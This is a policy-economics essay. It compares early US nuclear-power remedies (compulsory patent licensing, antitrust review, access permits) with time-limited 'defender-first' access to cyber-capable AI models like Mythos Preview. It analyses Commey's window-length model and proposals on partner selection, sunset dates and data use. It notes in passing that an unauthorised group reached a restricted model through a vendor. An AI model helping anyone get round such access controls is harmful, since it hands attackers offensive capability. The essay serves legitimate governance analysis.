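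In February 1954 President Eisenhower asked Congress to loosen the law on atomic energy. In a message quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*, he noted that the Navy had just launched a nuclear submarine, which had seemed doubtful in 1946. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* became law that August. It let companies build, own and run reactors under licence, although the government still owned the enriched uranium and leased it to them. One stated aim was to "strengthen free competition in private enterprise". Lawmakers doubted that competition would follow automatically, because much of the technology was still secret and only a few contractors had seen it.

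### Compulsory patent licences

Under the 1954 Act, the government generally owned inventions that contractors made at its expense. Section 153 dealt with important patents that private companies held. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* sets out two ways for a competitor to get a licence without the patent owner's consent.

The Commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention was "of primary importance in the production or utilization of special nuclear material" or atomic energy, and if licensing it was of primary importance to the Act's aims. It then had to license anyone whose authorised work depended heavily on the invention. Alternatively, a company that held or wanted a nuclear licence could ask for a particular patent. The Commission had to hold a hearing within 60 days and grant the request if it found that:

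- the invention was of primary importance to the field;
- the licence was of primary importance to the applicant's work;
- that work was of primary importance to the aims of the Act;
- the applicant could not get reasonable terms from the owner.

The owner received a "reasonable royalty fee", and no court could stop the licensee from using the invention.

Congress meant this power to be temporary. It first covered patents filed before September 1959, five years after the Act, but Congress extended the deadline by five years in 1959, 1964, 1969 and 1974. The power therefore covered 25 years of patents. Because the deadline applied to the filing date, a patent filed in August 1979 remained open to compulsory licensing until it expired, probably in the late 1990s.

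No company is known to have obtained a licence this way. The threat alone may have persuaded some owners to offer fair terms. A simpler explanation is that patents kept few competitors out, since the government already owned many of the important ones and licensed them freely.

### Antitrust review

Section 105 of the Act provided for an antitrust check before the Commission licensed a commercial reactor. Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010) gives the test as whether the licensed activity "would create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws". But the Commission could issue a commercial licence only after finding that the type of reactor had "practical value", and it did not make that finding for 16 years.

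Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, describes how the Commission licensed power plants as "research and development", which needed no antitrust review. In 1963 a New Jersey utility, Jersey Central Power and Light, announced that it would build a reactor without subsidies because doing so made economic sense. The coal industry twice petitioned the Commission to recognise that such reactors were commercial, and the Commission refused. It reasoned that a plant identical to an existing one could still count as research if it demonstrated that nuclear power was competitive. From 1967, cities that bought electricity from the licence applicants also tried to force a review, and the licensing boards rejected every attempt.

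Congress made antitrust review mandatory in 1970, but some earlier projects still did not undergo it. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that the Commission's successor had licensed a Florida reactor in 1976 without any antitrust inquiry.

After 1970, officials used the review often. By the end of 1975, the Justice Department had reviewed 69 of the 100 largest utilities, and 24 applications had conditions attached. Typical conditions required a large utility to sell smaller ones a share of its reactor or to carry their electricity over its power lines. The reviews examined only the companies that bought reactors, so they did nothing about the companies that made them.

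Even among utilities, the reviews' effect is doubtful. Smaller utilities owned part of 36% of reviewed nuclear plants, against 21% of comparable fossil-fuel plants, which were not reviewed. Cohen found that the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p ≈ 0.055). Utilities also had reason to share ownership without the reviews, since they were short of money and city-owned partners could borrow cheaply. By 1977, none of the 16 utilities told to carry other companies' power had published a general rate that any small utility could use. Cohen concludes that the reviews encouraged large and small utilities to cooperate when they could have competed.

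By the 1990s, companies were telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the antitrust review of license applications was unnecessary and outdated (NRC, 1997). In 2005, Congress amended the law to exempt new applications (Counsel Stack, *Antitrust provisions governing licenses*).

### Access permits

Companies could apply for access permits to see the Atomic Energy Commission's restricted data on civilian uses of atomic energy, provided their staff passed a security check. In January 1955 even the Commission's prices for reactor fuel were classified (Atomic Energy Commission, 1955), so a company without clearance could not properly estimate what a reactor would cost to run. The permits lasted two years and began to expire in May 1957, so the first were issued in about May 1955.

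Companies used this remedy heavily from the start. The Atomic Energy Commission (1957) counted 1,327 permits for access to classified information in June 1957, with holders including 153 utilities, 79 insurance companies and one tobacco company. The number of permits rose to 1,417 a year later. By mid-1957, permit holders had bought about 28,000 confidential and secret reports, and they could also use six classified libraries and attend technical meetings. The Commission made another 9,100 documents public in the first half of 1957. Federal regulations still provide for these permits.

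The permits seem to have helped suppliers of parts more than potential rivals to Westinghouse and GE. In June 1957, 90 permit holders listed an interest in making entire reactors, down from 100 six months earlier. Interest in components such as fuel elements, instruments and pumps rose from 241 to 287. These figures count plans rather than sales, and some holders listed several interests. Only a few of the 90 can have gone on to sell a large power reactor, because four companies came to supply nearly the whole American market.

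### Who sold the reactors

Westinghouse designed the reactor for the first full-scale American nuclear power plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The plant started up in December 1957 under the direction of the naval programme. GE built a small plant with a Californian utility the same year, then a much larger one near Chicago. The Atomic Energy Commission reported that both GE plants used only private money.

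The commercial market took off when GE sold Jersey Central its reactor at a fixed price in 1963. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. Under these "turnkey" contracts, the manufacturer delivered a finished plant and paid for any cost overrun. Both companies lost heavily but won customers and gained construction experience, a trade that fits Hagiu and Wright's theory.

The table shows who supplied the 104 power reactors licensed to operate in the United States in 2010.

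| Supplier | Reactors | Share | Early work for the naval programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 48 | 46% | First submarine reactor |
| GE | 35 | 34% | Sodium-cooled submarine reactor |
| Combustion Engineering | 14 | 13% | A submarine prototype |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 7 | 7% | Components for the first submarine reactor |

The table leaves out reactors that utilities cancelled or had already closed, so it is only a rough guide to sales. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered none for about 30 years. Later entrants had few new customers to compete for, and so had little chance to change these shares.

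### How light water became the standard

All four companies sold light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Canada chose heavy water, a rarer form, while Britain and France began with gas-cooled reactors. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), Cowan asks why light water came to dominate when many considered it inferior to other designs.

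Cowan attributes light water's dominance to increasing returns, the process Arthur described. The US Navy adopted light water early and spent heavily on developing it for submarines, where a compact reactor is valuable. Light water therefore had a large head start when utilities began to buy reactors, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready. Builders and operators learned something from every plant that made the next light-water plant cheaper or less risky, and much of that experience did not apply to gas-cooled reactors. In 1969 France abandoned its own gas-cooled design and switched to light-water reactors, which it built under a Westinghouse licence. Light-water designs now make up more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors.

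### Access, subsidy, scale or better technology

Early access explains GE's success less well than Westinghouse's. GE's submarine reactor was sodium-cooled, an approach the Navy abandoned. Its commercial reactors boiled water directly to make steam, a method that the government's Argonne National Laboratory had developed. GE's government work gave it experienced engineers, but not the design it later sold. Atomics International, a division of an aircraft maker, also had early access. It ran an experimental sodium-cooled reactor in California for the Commission but never became a major supplier of power reactors.

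Scale and existing customers explain more than early access does about which companies won. GE and Westinghouse already made most of the large turbines and generators that American utilities bought, and they could absorb losses on turnkey contracts that might have ruined a smaller company. Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox already sold boilers to utilities. Allis-Chalmers, a smaller turbine maker, built three small reactors and left the business. GE and Westinghouse would probably have been the favourites even if the government had published everything in 1946, so the advantage left to attribute to early access is much smaller than their 80% share suggests.

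Government money was essential to the industry as a whole. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) estimates that the Commission accounted for about 20% of federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s, and that around 40% of its research budget went to power reactors. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government also covered part of the liability for a nuclear accident. The department estimates that this subsidy was worth at least as much through 2005 as the Commission's entire research budget for civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972, but calls the estimate highly uncertain.

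The accident subsidy covered every manufacturer and reactor type, so it can't explain why Westinghouse outsold Babcock & Wilcox or why light-water reactors beat gas-cooled ones. Research money could explain both, because the Navy's spending went to particular companies and mostly to one technology. But the effects of that money are nearly impossible to separate from those of early access, since the same contracts provided the money, the secret data and the practice.

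Light water may also have won partly on merit. Several alternatives performed badly once utilities tried them. A sodium-cooled plant in Nebraska closed in 1964 after little more than a year, and fuel partly melted in a fast reactor in Michigan in 1966. Soviet engineers, who had no American contracts, also developed light-water power reactors. On Cowan's account, however, the alternatives failed more often because they had received less development. The Soviet Union also had a submarine programme, which may have favoured light water there too. Canada's heavy-water reactors worked well, so light water was not the only practical choice. As with Arthur's steam cars, nobody can test whether the outcome would have been the same with equal funding.

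The naval programme therefore probably determined which technology won, while companies' size and existing customers had more influence on which of them sold it. Early access strengthened both results by letting the contractors start sooner.

### Why the remedies did so little

Compulsory licensing addressed the wrong source of advantage. A company could not learn from a patent how to make a reactor vessel reliably, train operators or estimate the cost of a plant. Congress kept renewing the licensing power for 20 years without evidence that a lack of patent licences was keeping competitors out.

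Antitrust review came too late and examined the wrong companies. Congress made the review depend on a finding by the Commission, which was also responsible for promoting nuclear power and had little reason to burden its licensees. Generic drug makers exploit a similar weakness when they park their exclusivity.

The access permits came closer to solving the real problem, a lack of knowledge, but Westinghouse had been working on submarine reactors for about seven years when the first permits were issued. Reading reports could not replace that experience. The Commission's Power Demonstration Reactor Program went further to spread experience, by helping companies build plants in exchange for full technical and economic data. But the first plant under the programme, Yankee in Massachusetts, had a Westinghouse reactor, so the leading company gained still more experience.

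Like the permits, the scanning tools Anthropic shared with firms outside Glasswing spread written know-how but leave partners with months more practice. But a lack of practice should be less of a barrier in AI, because a security firm could start working with Fable 5 the day it went on sale, while a newcomer to nuclear power needed a customer willing to wait years for its first reactor.

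## A model of how long a defender-first window should last

Outsiders in the nuclear industry waited about seven years for the contractors' data, far longer than any AI window so far. How long an AI window should last depends on how fast defenders can use the time, how soon attackers find another route, and how much the delay harms everyone else. Commey combined these quantities in one model in July 2026 and has since revised it.

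A developer in the model already has a dangerous but useful AI system and chooses among four policies:

- controlled access, where the developer hosts the model and decides who may use it;
- a defender-first window, where selected defenders get the model at once and the public gets its weights later;
- immediate open weights with default safeguards;
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions.

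Commey's window therefore ends when anyone can download the model's parameters, whereas Project Glasswing ended when Anthropic began selling a model that it still hosted and could withdraw, as it did three days later.

### Who finds a substitute first

Commey separates two kinds of attacker. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can steal a model, distil it, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is public, so their numbers grow when access becomes easy. Ordinary defenders also want the model but often can't get it in the ways sophisticated adversaries can.

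In the model, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders under controlled access each find an adequate substitute at a random time. The chance of finding one in the next month doesn't depend on how long they have already searched. In the baseline, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λS of 0.95 a year and defenders at a rate λD of 0.70. The average wait is one divided by the rate, or about 13 months for adversaries and 17 for defenders. Commey chose the rates for illustration.

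Proposition 1 measures how much time each group spends with the capability, giving less weight to later years. For a group with rate λ and a discount rate ρ, that total is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). The baseline ρ is 0.35 a year, so a day of access a year from now counts for about 70% of a day today. Under restriction, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, a lead of about two discounted months for adversaries. Adversaries lead whenever their rate, λS, is higher than the defenders' rate, λD.

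Under Proposition 2, immediate release would add q·e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability by a future date t, where q is how useful the model is to the group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. After one year that chance is 50% for defenders and 39% for adversaries, so release adds more to defenders if the model is equally useful to both.

That result depends on the parameter values. In the baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries than to defenders (1.10 against 0.95), so release at any date within about the first seven months adds more to adversaries. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so release gives them nearly the full benefit. If defenders search faster than adversaries, the result reverses. With λS at 0.2 and λD at 1.5, release after a year adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders.

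Subtracting the defenders' chance of having a substitute from the adversaries' gives the access gap at time t:

e^(−λD·t) − e^(−λS·t)

With the baseline rates, the gap is about 0.11 after one year. It rises only slightly more before peaking at about 15 months, then falls to 0.06 after three years and 0.02 after five. The gap closes by itself because, in Commey's model, everyone eventually finds a substitute and nobody who finds one early uses it to pull further ahead. In terms of the earlier formula for a fading lead, the model has erosion but no feedback.

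The model treats selected partners the same way. If a limit never ended, an outsider would have a 50% chance of still lacking a substitute after one year and a 3% chance after five. Under a defender-first window, the partners' exclusivity ends on the day the weights become public. The baseline assumes that the world is then the same as if the weights had been open from the start, so no residual advantage remains.

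### Whether defenders deploy in time

A partner is not protected until it has patched its flaws, and Commey gives this work a random duration too, with a deployment rate μ. The window works as intended only if a partner finishes before adversaries find a substitute and before public release. Proposition 5 gives the probability for a window of τ years:

μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The fraction on the left is the probability that partners would beat adversaries if the window never ended. The bracketed term is the share of that probability that a window of length τ secures. The table shows the baseline, with μ at 2.5, and three variations.

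| Average time partners need | Average time adversaries need | 3-month window | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | No end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (baseline, μ = 2.5) | 12.6 months (λS = 0.95) | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 6 months (μ = 2) | 12.6 months | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4.8 months | 6 months (λS = 2) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 24 months (μ = 0.5) | 12.6 months | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

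Extending a window adds less and less protection. When partners need six months on average, the first three months of a window give a 35% chance of success. The next three add 17 percentage points, the following six add 12, and a whole second year adds 3. A lasting commercial or political advantage need not level off this way, because partners can keep signing customers and advising officials as long as the window is open.

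A nine-week window like Glasswing's gives a probability of about a third at the baseline rates. This estimate is too low for Glasswing if Anthropic's safeguards kept the most dangerous abilities away from attackers after general release, as the company intended.

Speeding up deployment helps more than lengthening the window. A partner that needs 4.8 months to deploy has a better chance with a six-month window than one that needs two years would have with an unlimited window. Open-source maintainers may be closer to the slow case, since by November they had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The case with faster adversaries may also be realistic. Commey cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, but cautions that the time between two releases is not the time a particular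 attacker needs to get a model working.

### Why the baseline favours 21 months

Commey then adds up the benefits and harms to society under each policy. Harm rises faster than the gap between attackers and defenders, so one large gap does more damage than two half its size. At the July baseline, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, or about 21 months. It scores −1.067, ahead of immediate open weights with safeguards at −1.112, controlled access at −1.459 and minimally restricted weights at −1.955. The units are arbitrary, so only the order of the scores and the relative differences between them are meaningful.

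A twenty-one-month window is surprisingly long, because the probability of timely deployment barely rises after twelve months. Calculating the welfare formula with the July values shows where the extra time helps.

| Window | Gain over immediate open weights with safeguards |
|---|---|
| 3 months | −0.001 |
| 6 months | 0.007 |
| 12 months | 0.030 |
| 21 months | 0.044 |

A three-month window is very slightly worse than none because only the selected defenders have the model during that time, and most of them haven't finished deploying. Between 12 and 21 months, waiting gains about 0.15 by postponing opportunistic misuse and the permanent loss that Commey attaches to publishing weights nobody can recall. The benefits the public forgoes and the other drawbacks of delay cancel nearly all of that gain. A better balance between defenders and sophisticated attackers adds only about 0.01.

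In the model, a long window is best mainly because the window ends with the release of open weights. A developer that plans to sell hosted access has much less reason to wait, because it can keep its safeguards in place and withdraw its AI model if something goes wrong. In Commey's revised version, the best window is zero at most adversary speeds when opportunistic misuse is low, and two years, the longest the model allows, when it is high.

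Landolt and colleagues get a much shorter window from the game described at the start. The game runs in weekly rounds, and their example is the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The best window was 24 weeks when the two sides raced over two software flaws. With a single flaw, the median was 12 weeks, and the middle 80% of simulations fell between 9 and 15. Glasswing's nine weeks is at the bottom of that range.

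Those figures are uncertain too. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what a week of delay costs a laboratory, so they tried a range of values and picked one that made the choice interesting. They took their estimates of the models' hacking and patching abilities from five simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They say the result supports a head start in general, not a precise duration. Their game also leaves out rival laboratories and any advantage that outlasts the window.

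### Adding a cost for political capture

Commey's model has one term that could include a lasting harm from restriction: I_C, the one-time losses under controlled access. Commey's examples are a break-in at the developer, political capture, and many users losing the same service at once. Political capture is close to the influence over permanent rules that a gatekeeper and its partners can acquire. The baseline sets I_C to zero and I_G, the loss from publishing safeguarded weights, to 0.38.

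A defender-first window of length τ incurs a fraction 1 − e^(−ρτ) of the loss I_C, where ρ is the discount rate. At the baseline rate, that fraction is 8% for a three-month window, 30% for a year and 45% for 21 months.

A modest loss changes the recommendation. Under the July baseline, releasing open weights immediately with safeguards beats a window of any length once I_C exceeds about 0.11, less than a third of I_G. The choice between a 21-month window and no window therefore depends on I_C, which the baseline assumes is zero and nobody has estimated.

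In the July version, Commey varied I_C from 0 to 0.65, along with ten other inputs, testing 2,048 combinations spread evenly across the chosen ranges. Controlled access was the best policy in 23.8% of combinations with I_C in the lowest quarter of its range and in 9.9% of those with I_C in the highest quarter. Across all combinations, open weights with safeguards was the best policy most often.

| Best policy | Share of combinations |
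|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.8% |
| Defender-first window | 32.1% |
| Controlled access | 15.9% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 8.2% |

These shares depend on which ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access won in about 6% of combinations when Commey narrowed every range and in about 30% when Commey widened them. The share for minimally restricted weights rose from 0.6% to 16.6%. In the revised version, which varies thirteen inputs, the shares still depend strongly on the ranges.

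The way the model spreads I_C over time also fits political capture poorly. Counting less of the loss for a short window makes sense for break-ins, which become more likely the longer the developer controls access, but a developer can gain influence over rules all at once. For a limit as short as the June export order on Fable 5, the formula would count about 2% of the loss, yet Anthropic's commitments to the government outlasted the order.

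### Adding an advantage that feeds itself

Other models contain the feedback that Commey leaves out. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a company that builds a product on someone else's AI model. It has one possible supplier in the first period and two in the second. While it uses the first supplier's model, it learns how to adapt that model cheaply. If the two suppliers then offer equally capable models on the same terms, the company stays with its original supplier when:

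k·Q1 ≥ η1

Q1 is how much work the company put into adapting the model in the first period, and k is how much that experience lowers its later costs. η1 is how much reusable technical information the original supplier made public, which also makes a rival's model easier to adopt. If the supplier publishes nothing, η1 is zero, and even a little learning is enough to keep the customer.

Selected partners are in much the same position, with one supplier during the window and others later. But Xu and colleagues assume the models are equally capable, and a rival with a clearly better model could still win the customer. They also find that a supplier has more trouble keeping customers who can reuse their experience with a different model, as they often can with general skills such as checking an AI's bug reports. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) derives a tipping point for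 this kind of feedback, below which early leads shrink and above which the leader moves towards monopoly, though its numbers are illustrative.

A rough calculation shows what such an advantage does to window length. Suppose a successful head start is worth V to society, and each year of window creates lasting harm worth K. Proposition 5 implies that the best window is:

τ = ln(μV/K) / (μ + λS)

With μ = 2 and λS = 0.95, the best window is about 12 months if K is a tenth of V, and under 6 months if K is half of V. If K is at least twice V, no window is worth having.

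K depends on how long the partners' lead lasts. If each month of window adds the same amount to the lead at the sunset, and harm is the size of the lead summed over its lifetime, then a lead that shrinks at a rate of 0.1 a month causes harm equal to 10 times its starting size, and one that shrinks at 0.02 a month causes 50 times. The slower rate therefore makes K five times as large, which in this example cuts the best window from 12 months to under 6. If the lead grows instead, the total harm has no limit unless something caps the partners' market share or later harms count for less.

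### Who would choose the wrong length

Commey expects a developer's own interests to push it to restrict access more than society needs. Controlled access protects the developer's subscription revenue, its customers' dependence and its supply of usage data, even if it doesn't improve security. Commey also describes the opposite case, in which a company publishes weights too freely because it wants to undercut a competitor or set a technical standard, and misuse harms other people.

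Landolt and colleagues expect a window to be too short, because the laboratory in their model loses money every week it waits. The two predictions fit different situations. A developer that can charge high prices to a small group gains from restriction, while one whose rival is about to release a similar model loses from it. Anthropic looked more like the second kind of developer in 2026, since it gave its partners credits and put a model built on Mythos on sale after nine weeks.

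### What the model leaves out

Access is all or nothing in Commey's model. In practice, a substitute can be good at one part of a task and weaker at another. GPT-5.5 was good at finding flaws but less good at turning them into working attacks. A partner can therefore lose its exclusive advantage in one kind of work months before it loses it in another.

The model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. If a Chinese laboratory publishes strong open weights, both groups can download them on the same day, and the access gap may close much sooner than the formula predicts. The model assumes constant rates too, although AI progress has sped up.

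In Commey's model, nothing leaks from the selected partners, but at least one unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview through an Anthropic vendor. A leak gives adversaries the AI model itself, and the risk probably rises with the number of partners, which weakens the case for a longer or wider window. However, Commey's model also leaves out ordinary defenders who find substitutes on their own during the window, which makes the window look less useful than it would be.

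The model also has no market. Partners don't compete with one another or with the firms left out, and nobody sets prices, signs contracts or changes supplier. The model can help compare how much protection different window lengths provide, but it cannot estimate how much market share a partner would keep.

Finally, the baseline assumes that everyone can use weights as soon as they are published. Commey tested delays of up to nine months and found that open release becomes less attractive when defenders take longer than sophisticated adversaries to start using the weights. A small hospital with no security engineers would probably take longer.

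## Which designs leave the smallest lasting advantage

Because Commey's model has no market, only the cases can show what position the favoured firms end up in, and their evidence is uneven.

| Case | Window | Gatekeeper | Who gained most | What remained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020–21 | 17 months | OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft's licence and stake; OpenAI lost its lead among businesses | Fair: years of market data, no comparison group |
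| Mythos Preview, 2026 | 9 weeks | Anthropic, though the White House opposed one expansion | Launch partners | A stronger model for vetted users; more flaws found | Fair on security, weak on sales |
| GPT-Rosalind, 2026 | 5 months | OpenAI | First drug companies | Unclear until patent applications appear | Weak |
| Fable 5 export order, 2026 | 19 days | US government | Officials | Anthropic's commitments, with no end date | Good on the commitments, weak on their effect |
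| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 13 days | OpenAI, with government clearance | About 20 customers | Probably little | Weak |
| Generic drugs, since 1984 | 180 days | Congress and the FDA | First challenger | Higher sales for at least 30 months | Strong on being first, fair on the legal period itself |
| Nuclear power, 1940s–50s | About 7 years | Atomic Energy Commission | Westinghouse and GE | About 80% of US reactors in 2010 | Good on shares, weak on causes |

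Leads from having the better model faded once a competitor matched it. The lasting advantages rested on things that customers or officials were slow to change, such as Microsoft's licence, a pharmacy's standing order or a promise to the Commerce Department. The cases differ most in how often buyers choose again. AI customers can switch every few months, while a utility that bought a reactor was committed for decades.

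A good design should therefore stop firms from turning a short technical lead into contracts, habits or rules before rivals can compete. Admitting rivals during the window is the best-supported way to do this, because the drug records measure its effect. The evidence for the other designs is thinner, but several of them reduce safety little or not at all.

Policy researchers had raised the competition problem before Mythos. A 2025 report co-written by Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon noted that favouring some defenders might harm competition, but left the question for further study. The report coined the term "differential access" for giving defenders a lead over attackers, and described three approaches: developers could spread low-risk tools widely, vet users of riskier ones, or reserve the most dangerous abilities for a few defenders. It also proposed a small coalition of organisations such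 as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that all three became Glasswing partners.

### An end date that someone has to renew

A fixed end date limits how long partners can sign customers and advise officials without competition. De Mooy wants a time limit on the government's review, after which the developer could release its model by default. Officials who wanted more time would have to cite the law that allowed it and explain their reasons in writing. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* (2026) proposes a similar rule for emergency orders against models already on sale. Congress would get a written finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

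A 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 order, which lasted 19 days. A written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic complained that officials gave it no specific details to answer.

An end date also does little if renewal is automatic. If officials reconsider a limit every 30 days, with the same chance of renewal each time, it lasts 60 days on average when that chance is 50% (30 / (1 − 0.5)) and 300 days when it is 90%. Congress renewed its nuclear patent-licensing power four times, although no company is known to have used it.

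Anyone who wants to renew a limit should therefore have to produce evidence. Commey suggests that a developer record at the outset what would lead it to reconsider the decision, and estimate each group's chance of getting the capability with and without release. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, would require officials to show that open or foreign models don't already have the same capability. On the public evidence, the Fable 5 order would not have met this requirement.

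Developers that restrict their own models face no outside deadline. The 2025 report suggested a shared time limit, such as 90 days, for major software makers to check their products with a new model. Glasswing's nine weeks would have been within that limit.

A published end date is a safety risk because the limit may expire before the flaws are fixed. Glasswing's limit ended before maintainers had fixed most of the open-source flaws that Mythos found. Attackers can also plan around the date. Renewing the limit only for the most dangerous functions would reduce both risks and still let the rest of the model go on sale.

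### Two suppliers, and rivals among the partners

Competition during a period of limited access weakens a favoured firm's hold on customers. In generic drugs, a second seller during the 180-day exclusivity period more than halved the first generic maker's revenue over the next 30 months. During a temporary limit on AI distribution, the laboratories that supply models can compete with each other, as can the partners that use them.

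Glasswing's named partners included rivals in cloud computing and security software, but only one bank. Singh, writing in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication at the University of Chicago, argues that Google could secure its browser before competitors had the same chance. This example is weak because Mozilla also used Mythos on Firefox. Singh makes a stronger point about smaller security firms, which had to compete with CrowdStrike while CrowdStrike had a better tool.

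Singh also warns that Glasswing may have broken Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade, if its members collectively shut others out. Proving this would require evidence that the partners agreed to exclude rivals. According to the public record, Anthropic chose the partners, and US law generally lets a single supplier choose its customers.

A second supplier protects a firm that the first one rejects, as OpenAI's cyber programme does for security teams. The White House also planned to have federal agencies keep several AI providers, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. But AI suppliers are less independent than they look. *The “Safety” Cartel*, an essay on antitrust and AI safety, notes that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon were also Glasswing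 partners.

A second supplier adds a second set of model parameters that someone could steal. Suppliers that fear losing customers may also lift their limits too early. Adding rivals as partners is safer, because they all use a model that the developer hosts and can withdraw.

### Who chooses the partners

Published criteria and an outside selector reduce favouritism, and appeals let excluded firms challenge it. De Mooy proposes publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review and letting developers appeal to a different government authority. The tests themselves could stay secret. Export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. A policy memo announced in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) recommends published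 criteria for trusted partners and independent assessment of models.

Maldonado focuses on companies that officials order to withdraw a model. These companies would get written notice, time to respond and fix the problem, set deadlines and a right of appeal.

The Atlantic Council essay proposes dividing the work among agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate models, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict one only after a written finding from the center. The government's cybersecurity agency would supply information about threats. This would make it harder for a single office to use safety as a pretext. But the essay acknowledges that the center is short of money and has no confirmed director, and that companies may stop sharing information if doing so can lead to enforcement.

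Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, published a proposal to base eligibility on the harm that an organisation's failure would cause, and to make the criteria and application process public. Its four authors work at Comcast, a network operator that would be a strong candidate under this rule. Their argument that no single laboratory understands every kind of infrastructure is still sound, and Glasswing's limited coverage of hospitals and utilities supports it.

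A neutral selector is harder to find. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would have regulators, not developers, run the access tiers. But governments have interests too. Mowshowitz writes that the European Union pressed Anthropic to admit key EU firms, that Anthropic wanted to agree, and that the White House refused. The Atomic Energy Commission also put off antitrust review of its own licensees for 16 years.

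*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by an adviser who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, proposes an industry body with its own board and funding, and with every leading AI laboratory as a member. It would be modelled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which every US nuclear utility joined after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The industry's safety record improved, but nuclear power stagnated for decades. The Federal Trade Commission could bring a deception case against a member that publicly adopted the body's code and then broke it. The essay warns that a badly designed body could become a cartel, with competitors having to ask incumbents for licences.

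These procedures add little safety risk if an applicant has no access while its appeal is pending. Impostors can learn what to imitate from published criteria, so the selector still has to check identities and past work. A simpler step would be for Anthropic and OpenAI to publish how many applicants they refuse and how many of those sell competing products. They could do this without revealing any security information.

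### Defensive use only

Project Glasswing limited partners to defensive work, which should stop them from using their exclusive access to develop unrelated products. Singh suggests that the Justice Department could check this through a business review letter, which gives the department's opinion on whether a planned collaboration is likely to break antitrust law. The letter could also cover how long exclusivity lasts and which information partners may exchange. The department quickly issued several of these letters during the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together.

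The rule works better for Apple than for CrowdStrike, because Apple can repair its phones without gaining a new product to sell, while CrowdStrike sells defensive work. The rule also can't stop employees from learning how to direct the model. GE's engineers similarly gained useful experience from a submarine reactor unlike the ones GE later sold.

Limiting use to defence makes misuse less likely, though it delays other benefits, such as faster programming. To enforce the limit, the developer must monitor how partners use the model, which also gives it more data about their work.

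### Sharing findings and tools

A duty to share would reduce the partners' lead in knowledge. Cisco and Anthropic shared some of their Glasswing tools voluntarily, but Aspen Digital's proposal would require participants to pass on lessons promptly through existing security networks. Singh warns that competitors who swap technical information in private can break antitrust law, so publishing it is safer than circulating it among partners.

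In nuclear power, sharing documents through access permits could not replace the contractors' practical experience. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to fund tools that hospitals and water utilities can run, and engineers to install them. They cite a US programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals. They doubt that the market will do this alone, because these customers are too few and varied to give security vendors much reason to build for them.

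The 2025 report also suggested that a developer could keep the riskiest models to itself and use them to test other organisations' defences. The tested organisation would learn its weaknesses without getting the model. This would suit a small utility well, but the utility would depend more on the developer, which would also see the utility's most sensitive systems.

Sharing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers, so the duty to share should apply after a patch or a set delay. In an early study, Mosk found that the Glasswing firms' extra disclosures did not lead to more attacks, though it can't show whether customers installed the patches.

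### Partners' data and the freedom to leave

A ban on training with partners' data would stop a developer from gaining as OpenAI did when it trained InstructGPT on customers' prompts. The benefit of such a ban is disputed. *Is Data Really A Barrier to Entry?* (2026), a Mercatus Center paper, challenges the theory that large stores of user data could make a few AI firms unassailable. GPT-3's rivals found other training data, which partly supports the paper's position. Expert records of how to find and confirm a serious software flaw are harder to replace, so a ban matters more during a specialised limited release like Glasswing.

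A ban should still let the developer monitor partners for misuse and train its safety filters on what it finds. Without that exception, the safeguards for general release would improve more slowly. The developer would also lose material for training a better bug-finding model, which would hurt defenders.

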